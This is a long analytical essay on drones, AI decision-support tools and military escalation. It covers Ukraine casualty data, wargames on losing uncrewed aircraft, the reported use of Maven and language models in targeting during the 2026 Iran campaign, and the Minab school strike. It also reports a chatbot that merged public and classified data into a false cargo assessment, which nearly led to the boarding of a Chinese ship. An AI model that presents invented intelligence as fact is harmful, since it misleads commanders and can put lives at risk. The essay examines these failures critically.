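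If the number of missions rises by a factor *k* and the risk per mission falls by a fraction *c*, losses change by a factor of *k*(1 − *c*). A 60 percent cut in risk therefore saves lives only if there are less than 2.5 times as many missions as before. With a 90 percent cut, missions could increase almost tenfold and losses would still be lower.

Ukraine's monthly robot missions rose 4.2-fold between January and November 2026, but this figure is not *k*, because a robot that took over an existing trip did not change the total number of trips. Calculating *k* would require a count of all trips, including those that soldiers still make. Losses may also shift to other tasks. A soldier who no longer carries ammunition may hold a trench instead, which could be safer or more dangerous.

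In the example, the brigade delivered three times as much but had 20 percent more casualties, so a commander who had promised that robots would reduce casualties would have been wrong. The robots may still have been worth using, because the extra ammunition may have saved a position or the extra trips may have brought out wounded soldiers.

Published casualty figures do not establish whether unmanned systems reduced casualties in Ukraine. *Russian casualties in Ukraine top 1.2 million, report says* (Berry, 2026) cites a January 2026 CSIS estimate that Russia had suffered over 1.2 million killed, wounded and missing since February 2022, twice Ukraine's losses. Such a total covers nearly four years, so it cannot show whether Ukrainian losses fell after the robots were introduced.

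### The opponent's soldiers

Drones now cause most of the casualties on both sides. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, one of the country's intelligence services, attributes 70 to 80 percent of killed and wounded soldiers in both armies to drones, but does not explain how it reached the figure. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, attributes up to 90 percent of Russian casualties to small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video.

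President Zelenskyy said that drones struck 35,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025 alone, counting both the dead and those too badly wounded to return. The journalist Kabachynskyi reports that each strike must be verified before it officially counts, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with estimates of losses from all weapons. The Latvian report puts Russia's killed and seriously wounded at just over 25,000 a month in 2025. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*, Ukraine's General Staff counted an average of 32,800 Russian losses a month between February and June 2026. Either December was exceptionally deadly or the counts use different definitions.

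Drones' large share of casualties also doesn't show that they raised the total, because they may have killed soldiers whom artillery would otherwise have killed. Euromaidan Press puts Russian losses at 106,000 in 2022, 253,000 in 2023, 430,000 in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025. Losses fell slightly in 2025 as drones spread, but Russia was also replacing mass assaults with infiltration by small groups, partly because of the drones.

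The share of casualties who die may have changed more than the total number of casualties. According to ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026), analysts at the Ukrainian foundation Come Back Alive estimate that the dead rose from 30 percent of Russian losses to 56 percent by late 2025, and they attribute the rise partly to drones. At those rates, deaths would nearly double even if total casualties stayed the same.

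Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimated Russian losses in 2025 at 416,550, including about 110,000 dead, or 26 percent of the total. The analysts' figure of 56 percent describes only the end of the year, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Ukraine's drones are meant to inflict heavy Russian losses. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's unmanned forces, told the Economist that drones had killed or disabled at least 8,776 more Russians since the start of winter than Moscow could replace, according to the Kyiv Independent. An alliance might reasonably want the same result in a war, but if it then says drones reduce casualties, it should specify which side's casualties it means.

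### Civilians

Drones could in principle spare civilians, because an operator can watch a house for hours and wait for a family to leave before firing, whereas the crew of a fast jet may have minutes. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* lists greater accuracy and lower risk to civilians among the advantages of armed drones. But precision helps only if someone has chosen the right target, a problem raised by the civilian deaths at Minab, in Iran.

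Cheap long-range drones have also made it easier to attack cities and power stations every night. Russia launched about 15,000 drones at Ukraine in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to a CSIS figure that Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) cites. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau reports that Russia was launching an average of 85 Shahed attack drones a day in January 2025 and 170 to 190 a day by November. Even at the January rate, Russia would launch about 31,000 in a year, about twice the total for the previous two years.

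The formula for soldiers applies here too. Suppose air defences stop 90 percent of drones. If 85 are launched in a day, eight or nine get through, and if 180 are launched, 18 do. To keep the damage from rising when launches increase from 85 to 180, the defenders would have to stop more than 95 percent. A drone with a smaller warhead than a missile may do less harm per attack, but a larger number of attacks can still do more harm in total.

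### Does lower risk make leaders readier to use force?

In the formula, *M* also includes missions in wars that a government would not otherwise have fought. Voters in democracies dislike losing soldiers, so leaders hesitate to begin operations in which many may die. They hesitate less when machines replace soldiers. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky.

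Walsh and Schulzke tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each participant read an invented news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its goal was to fight terrorists, restrain a hostile state, stop mass killings or protect a government from its internal opponents. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

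Participants supported drone strikes more than ground operations for all four goals. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the goal was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small, about the same size as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip opinion when a country is closely divided, but would not make an unpopular war popular. They add that a lower threshold for using force could have good effects if it made governments more willing to stop a massacre.

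A later experiment casts doubt on even this modest effect. People who read that a government has chosen drones may guess why, for example that the area is too dangerous for troops, and that guess may affect their support. In McDonald and Walsh (2020), participants learned that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for military action then did not differ between the two.

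This weakens the claim that voters support force more because a drone carries it out, but governments may still behave differently when they have drones. Leaders can order small operations that most voters never hear about, and officers decide many missions without consulting public opinion. The robot landing on Kinburn Spit shows that an army will send a machine where it might hesitate to send people again, although Ukraine was already at war and had raided the same coast with soldiers.

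### When the aircraft that is lost has no crew

Drones may also make a crisis less dangerous once it has begun. In *Wargame of Drones*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses only a machine, and calls this "remote-controlled restraint".

He tested the idea by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response plan. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country in a territorial dispute with a US ally, uses a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. For four teams the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

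| Outcome | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended retaliatory military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The three teams that chose strikes were the three with a crewed aircraft, which is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, any three of the seven teams would have been equally likely to choose strikes. There are 35 such combinations, so the chance of this result would have been one in 35, or about 3 percent. Seven games are too few to estimate how large the effect would be in a real crisis.

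The teams' discussions help explain their choices. Participants who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Participants who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and recovering the bodies, even though a recovery meant sending troops into Katunia. One of these teams chose to hit a single missile site from the ally's airspace to avoid provoking Katunia further.

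The game did not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing lives, because the people aboard the crewed aircraft died. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US officers, varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Real cases fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But governments had other reasons for their choices in each case, and there are too few incidents to separate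 those reasons from the effect of having no crew aboard.

All the players were on the American side, and most were officers, who might worry less about public anger than elected leaders would. They also faced only one loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps shooting down drones, and sooner in countries with small fleets. The United States might therefore consider the loss of five drones minor while an ally such as Estonia considers it serious.

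### More incidents, each less likely to escalate

Restraint after losing a drone may encourage the other side to shoot. In a second wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft. Whether drones make war more or less likely therefore depends on how many extra incidents they cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, measured both effects in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. It surveyed 259 Americans in 2016 about a territorial dispute, asking half about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

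| Action | Approval with a drone | Approval with a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send our aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing ours, shoot down their next aircraft, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

As a rough illustration, treat these approval rates as the chances that governments take each step. The chance that a government sends a drone, a rival shoots it down and the first government retaliates is 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or 8.6 percent. For a crewed aircraft it is 0.42 × 0.45 × 0.64, or 12.1 percent. On these numbers, drones make escalation about 29 percent less likely each time a government considers a flight. But if drones are so cheap that governments consider flights more than 1.4 times as often, the total risk of escalation is higher than with crewed aircraft.

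Survey approval is a poor measure of what governments do, and the results depend on who is surveyed. Among 263 people in India, the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to support for shooting down an aircraft or for retaliating. They were also much more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. CNAS suggests that long experience of border clashes with Pakistan may explain this. A government that assumed its rival would not react strongly to losing a drone could therefore be badly wrong.

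The restraint also concerns the loss of a drone, rather than deaths caused by one. Lin-Greenberg's Predator was unarmed and flying over an ally's territory with permission. If it had first bombed a Katunian barracks, Katunia would have had its own dead to avenge, and it would have mattered little to Katunia that the drone had no pilot.

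## What happens to checking when the pace rises

Somebody has to check an aircraft's target even when it has no crew, and critics of AI decision support fear that a faster pace leaves less time to do so. The best evidence so far comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. On its first day, a US missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

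### What Maven did in the campaign

According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and help planners rank targets and choose weapons. After a strike, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

It is less clear how many targets the software itself found. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the extent of Maven's use in Iran as unclear, and later accounts conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven, does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI-Enabled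 Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that another model, xAI's Grok, generated 2,000 of the targets in the first four days. The accounts may differ partly in wording. If a model picks a location out of an intelligence report and an analyst turns it into a target, either could be credited with finding it.

### Targets suggested and targets struck

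Published figures for the campaign's pace also differ, partly because they measure different things. Several of the figures below come from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | about 900 | Strikes | The Cove |
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | Targets that AI recommended | The Cove |
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | Targets struck | Admiral Cooper |
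| First 96 hours | about 5,000 | Targets struck | Woodcock and Dorsey |
| To March 11 | over 5,500 | Targets struck | Admiral Cooper |
| First 13 days | 15,000 | Targets struck | Pentagon briefing |
| First 38 days | over 13,000 | Targets struck by US forces | White House |

The figure of more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day has the best source because it comes from Cooper, who commanded the campaign. The software may also have recommended about 1,000 targets that day, but they may not have been the same ones. If they were, the reviewers rejected almost nothing. If many of the targets struck came from files that staff had compiled over several years, the reviewers may have rejected hundreds of the software's suggestions. Nobody has published how many targets were in both groups, so the totals do not show how often people overruled the software.

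The later figures can't all measure the same thing either, because US forces can't have struck 15,000 targets in 13 days and only 13,000 in 38. Cooper's figure for March 11, the twelfth day, was 5,500, so the 15,000 probably includes Israeli strikes. The figure of 5,000 in four days probably includes them too, because otherwise US forces would have struck only about 500 targets in the following eight days.

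### How long each review could take

At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, US forces struck one every 86 seconds on average. This is the interval between targets, and a reviewer may have had much longer to look at each one. If *N* people each work *H* hours and share *M* targets equally, the time for each target is

review time = *N* × *H* / *M*.

Nobody has published the number of reviewers, so most rows of the table use an assumed figure of 20, the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps team that used Maven in exercises.

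| Reviewers | Hours each works | Time per target, for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 24, without rest | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 48, without rest | 58 minutes |
| 100 | 12 | 72 minutes |

The Cove divides 12 hours by 900 strikes to calculate that people had less than 48 seconds to review each target. That would be true only if one person reviewed every target and nobody had started reviewing them before the war.

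Much of the checking happens before the day of a strike. Fixed sites such as military bases are usually "deliberate" targets, which staff select in advance. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, US Central Command keeps a list of these targets, which the United States has built up over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers then look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. So although the first day was the busiest, its targets had probably had the most preparation. The average over the first 38 days was 342 targets a day, which would give 20 people working around the clock 84 minutes for each. But staff had to find some of the later targets during the war, without years of files to draw on.

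Allies could have much less time to check targets. A country that contributes to a joint operation can traditionally play a "red card", which means its representative refuses to take part in a strike that would break national rules. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli points out that the representative needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. One officer examining all 1,000 targets around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. If only 50 of the strikes involved that country's forces or bases, the officer would have 29 minutes for each. But the country's radars and other sensors may also have supplied data for the other 950, and its representative might never see those targets.

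### The strike on the school in Minab

The intended target was a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the schoolyard. The US target database still listed the school as part of the base.

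At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

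Staff following the military's own rules should have caught the error. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, who said staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. They often went much longer. The analyst put the number of potential targets in Iran in the hundreds of thousands. If there were 200,000 and each needed a two-hour review every four years, the reviews would take 100,000 hours a year and require about 57 full-time analysts for Iran alone. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which focused more on missiles and on countries such as China.

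Before the war, both databases displayed warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's investigation for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly in the last phase before the war and the first weeks of fighting. Analysts therefore updated the most dangerous targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The data on many lower-priority sites, including the base at Minab, was not updated.

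Later checks also failed or never took place. Reviewers who noticed anything odd in the final 24 to 48 hours would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The US military can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has established whether Central Command used it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

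Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, including 123 children, although in March the chair of the UN's mission on Iran had spoken of more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. Some of the confusion may arise because 168 is a total in one account and the number of children in another.

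### What the inquiry has found

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the details come mainly from unnamed officials. Within a week of the strike, two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. One official said a separate investigation announced in March had replaced it, but one of CNN's sources said the military could have done both.

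The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved many possible mistakes. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3. The report was still unpublished on November 26, when O'Connor wrote about it.

Officials have therefore said little more about AI's role since March, when they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". Bloomberg's sources later said that the Maven software, using the outdated record, had included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired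 general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment.

### Old data or too little time

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts for missing changes in the satellite images and for overlooking public information about the school or failing to put it in the database. Even an internet search would have found the school. The sources think AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can go through far more material.

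Similar mistakes happened before Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and that another US strike killed ten civilians in 2021. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, which suggests that pressure can be dangerous even without AI.

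Oktenli blames the pace. He compares Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners had chosen the weapons and checked the targets well in advance, and some of this work took years, so the crews carried out decisions that others had made without time pressure. In Epic Fury, he argues, compressing the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time when somebody would have asked whether nine-year-old data were still correct.

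He acknowledges that a few closely watched sites are easier to strike accurately than a long list. The difference in numbers also makes Midnight Hammer weak evidence for his argument. Suppose one target in 1,000 is wrong, however carefully staff work. The chance of at least one mistake is 0.3 percent among three sites and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, among 1,000 targets. Midnight Hammer would almost certainly have avoided such a mistake even if its procedures were no better.

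CNN's reporting also conflicts with part of Oktenli's explanation. He writes that no step required anyone to ask whether the data was still accurate, but the databases displayed warnings to check this, and commanders bypassed them. The target list was also not being prepared in seconds. The pressure on analysts began before the war, when they still had time to choose which records to update.

The software may still have contributed. Commanders may have demanded so many targets because Maven made it possible to handle them. Albergotti's sources also mostly described what would normally happen to a deliberate target, whereas CNN and Bloomberg later described what people did in this case. Woodcock and Dorsey take a position between the two explanations. They think AI did not create the false record, but helped turn it into an attack faster and left fewer opportunities to notice the mistake.

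On the public evidence, outdated data and haste both contributed, but Maven's role remains uncertain. The military could reduce that uncertainty by releasing its logs. These might show when the base entered the first day's list, who opened its record and for how long, and whether the warning appeared on the screen where officers approved the strike. If staff had selected the base years earlier and nobody relied on Maven's recommendation, Albergotti's sources would be largely right. If the base entered the list because Maven recommended it, and an officer approved it within a minute or two without seeing the warning, Oktenli's argument would be much stronger.

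Researchers could also run an experiment in which they give experienced analysts the old Minab file along with other targets, and vary both the time allowed and whether Maven recommends the strike. If analysts with two hours miss the school as often as those with two minutes, the problem is the file. If they find it only when they have more time, pace matters. If they find it less often when Maven recommends the target, they are trusting the software too much.

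### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. An officer who approves a target because Maven ranked it highly, without opening a recent image, might make both mistakes.

People can be especially prone to this when the machine is usually right. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recommendations are correct. A reviewer who has just approved 80 good targets has little reason to expect that the next one is a school. Reviewers with enough time might catch eight of the ten errors, while tired and hurried reviewers might catch three. The number of errors that get through would then rise from two to seven, even though the software is just as accurate. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that approval could become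 "a mere formality".

Deferring to the software can also make a team less accurate than its analysts would be on their own. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which human analysts identified 84 percent of objects correctly and Maven about 60 percent, falling to less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed or disappeared. These figures also concern recognising objects in images, while the problem at Minab was an old record of what a building was used for.

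*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on how much people trust such advice. It involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They could change their answer after getting advice they understood to come from either a human analyst or an AI system.

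People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly too much. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also made a difference.

A short introduction to AI could therefore make some officers less careful, because they would go from suspecting the system to trusting it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers might check more carefully, or they might check less because experience has taught them that the system is usually right. The experiment also compared types of advice and levels of knowledge but not deadlines, so it does not show how quickly mistakes increase as review time shrinks.

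### Spending the saved time on checking

Advocates can reply that software gives people more time to check because it does the routine work. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data, which leaves about two minutes for analysis in a one-hour task. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the analyst has 55 minutes for analysis and can spend most of it looking for mistakes.

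This works only if commanders don't use all the saved time to strike more targets. If the same analyst handles eight targets an hour, each gets seven and a half minutes, which leaves two and a half for analysis, about as much as before. At 12 targets an hour, there is no time left for analysis. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

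More time also helps little if reviewers see only the same outdated record. An analyst could study the Minab entry for an hour and still believe that the school was part of a naval base. The reviewer needs information from elsewhere, such as last month's satellite image, a public map or the note from 2019. Software could help a great deal. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person.

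Suppose such a tool flagged 50 of the first day's 1,000 targets, and each took one person half an hour to investigate. Twenty people could finish in 75 minutes. They would still need to examine a sample of the other 950, or they would come to assume that a target without a flag was safe.

The flags also have to be hard to ignore. Commanders at the start of the Iran war could bypass the warnings in their databases. Maven could block strike preparation from any record more than five years old until an officer attached a recent image and signed for it. This would delay some attacks, and a commander might lose the chance to hit a base before the people there left. Waiting a day for a new image would usually do little harm if the target were a fixed, lower-priority site such as the one at Minab, but the decision to wait is much harder when a missile launcher is about to move.

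Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies existing tasks. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. He also considers checks after a strike essential, because without them a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. After Minab, investigators interviewed the service members involved. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

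## How a faster tempo can cause unintended escalation

The strike on Minab happened during a war, but a similar mistake in a crisis between states still at peace could start one.

A faster tempo can make unintended escalation more likely in four ways. Forces may act on false information before anyone checks it. A government may attack because it fears that its opponent is about to. Automated systems may react to each other before people can step in. An opponent may misread a government's signal of restraint or receive it too late.

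### False information and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

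An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced a conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a formal report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the report looked like any other intelligence report and that commanders treated it as accurate.

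Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what followed. Two sources said armed troops were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, and found that the analyst, at a special operations command, had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then halted the operation.

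The account comes only from four unnamed sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

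Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and the Minab strike. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they name Special Operations Command Pacific as the command that distributed the report. But they cite public reporting, so the letter does not independently confirm CNN's account. They also want investigators to find out whether the military has had other serious failures that it has not disclosed. CNN's sources said there had been comparable errors before.

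"Almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and an earlier dispute suggests it may be too strong. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with China's agreement and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute ended peacefully. Intelligence agencies were making this kind of mistake long before chatbots. But in 1993 the governments had weeks to arrange the search, and no armed team boarded the ship by surprise. A boarding in the middle of a war, with Chinese sailors perhaps resisting, would have been considerably more dangerous.

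The boarding would have been a deliberate act based on a false belief. If China had responded more forcefully than American leaders expected, the escalation would have been inadvertent, even though it began with a software error.

CNN's account doesn't give the time between the chatbot's answer and the first take-off, so it doesn't show that haste caused the near miss. An invented example shows how haste could cause one. Planning an interception takes ten hours, and a close check of the intelligence takes six. If both start together, the check finishes four hours before the planning. If software cuts the planning to three hours and the check still takes six, the troops are ready three hours before anyone knows that the report is false. A rule that no boarding may start until the check is finished would solve the problem, but the troops would have to wait three hours. In that time, a cargo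 ship moving at 15 knots travels 45 nautical miles, which matters little in the open ocean but could matter a great deal if the ship is about to reach port.

Someone also has to know that a check is needed. A label saying a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted one much earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, while the Pentagon aims to give AI models to all three million of its personnel. If each of them asked one question a month and one answer in a million led to a dangerous false report, there would be three such reports a month.

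Sharing a false report can make it look more reliable. For example, the United States might send the report on the ship to Britain, whose analysts mention it in a summary for other allies. An Italian officer then sees an American report and a British one that agree, although both come from the same chatbot answer. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Exchanging summaries faster will also spread such errors faster, unless each summary lists its original sources.

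Air defence operators may have almost no time to recheck a target. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile, and its operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The mistake did not cause escalation because the victims were allies, but it might if a battery in Poland shot down a Russian jet in the same way.

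### The fear of being struck first

Even accurate information can be dangerous if each side believes it must attack before the other does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he sees that the householder thinks so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

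A simple model shows when this fear is strong enough to cause a war. If a side strikes first, the war costs it *a*. If its opponent strikes first, the war costs it *b*, which is larger because it loses aircraft and headquarters before it can use them. If nobody strikes, the cost is zero. A side that thinks an attack has probability *p* expects waiting to cost *p* × *b*, while striking costs *a* for certain. It therefore strikes if

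*p* > *a*/*b*.

Now suppose the side believes there is a 1 percent chance that its opponent is about to attack. Its warning system detects 95 percent of real attacks but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of cases where no attack is coming. In 10,000 such crises, the system would correctly warn of 95 of the 100 real attacks and give 495 false alarms in the 9,900 crises without an attack. Only 95 of the 590 warnings would be correct, so one warning raises the estimated chance of attack to about 16 percent.

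Whether 16 percent is enough depends on how much worse it is to be struck first. The table compares a side with *a*/*b* = 0.4 to one with *a*/*b* = 0.1. The second check is as accurate as the first and uses independent data.

| Information | Estimated chance of attack | If *a*/*b* = 0.4 | If *a*/*b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1% | Waits | Waits |
| One warning | 16% | Waits | Strikes |
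| One warning, then a negative check | 1% | Waits | Waits |
| Two warnings | 78% | Strikes | Strikes |

A side with a ratio of 0.1 starts a war after a single warning, even though there is an 84 percent chance that no attack is coming. A second check that came back negative would return its estimate of the chance of an attack to 1 percent, and it would wait. The danger is greatest when this side thinks it has no time for the second check. Repeating the first check would not help. If the analyst in the Chinese ship case had asked the same chatbot the same question again, a matching answer would have added almost no evidence.

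The opponent can do this calculation too. Suppose it knows that the nervous side will strike after one warning. The chance that the nervous side is planning an attack may be only 1 percent, but the chance that it strikes is about 6 percent, because a false alarm could also trigger a strike. If the opponent then gets a warning from its own equally accurate system, its estimate rises from 6 to 55 percent. With a ratio of 0.4, it would normally wait, but now it strikes, even though neither side wanted a war or made a mistake in its calculations.

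Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. In the model, stability improves as *a*/*b* gets closer to one. AI decision support could reduce the ratio by increasing *b*. An opponent that saw US forces strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in a day may conclude that it would lose most of its missiles if it waited. Dispersed aircraft, hardened shelters and spare headquarters reduce *b*, so they give leaders less reason to hurry.

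A more accurate warning system can make one side less likely to strike by mistake but lead another to strike on a false alarm. If AI cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the side with a ratio of 0.1 would be ten times less likely to strike by mistake. But the side with a ratio of 0.4, which used to wait for a second warning, would now act on the first, because one warning would mean a 66 percent chance of attack. Its chance of striking because of a single false alarm would rise from zero to about 0.5 percent.

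Few wars seem to have begun mainly because one side feared an imminent attack. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter reported only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. Real leaders have more choices than the model allows. They can move aircraft to other bases, put crews on alert or telephone the opponent. They also hesitate to start a war that the world will blame on them. But most of these leaders had days or weeks to use such alternatives, so the record is less reassuring about a crisis in which leaders have an hour.

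### Automated systems reacting to each other

The usual example of automated systems getting out of control is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then largely recovered. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, has warned that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war" in the same way.

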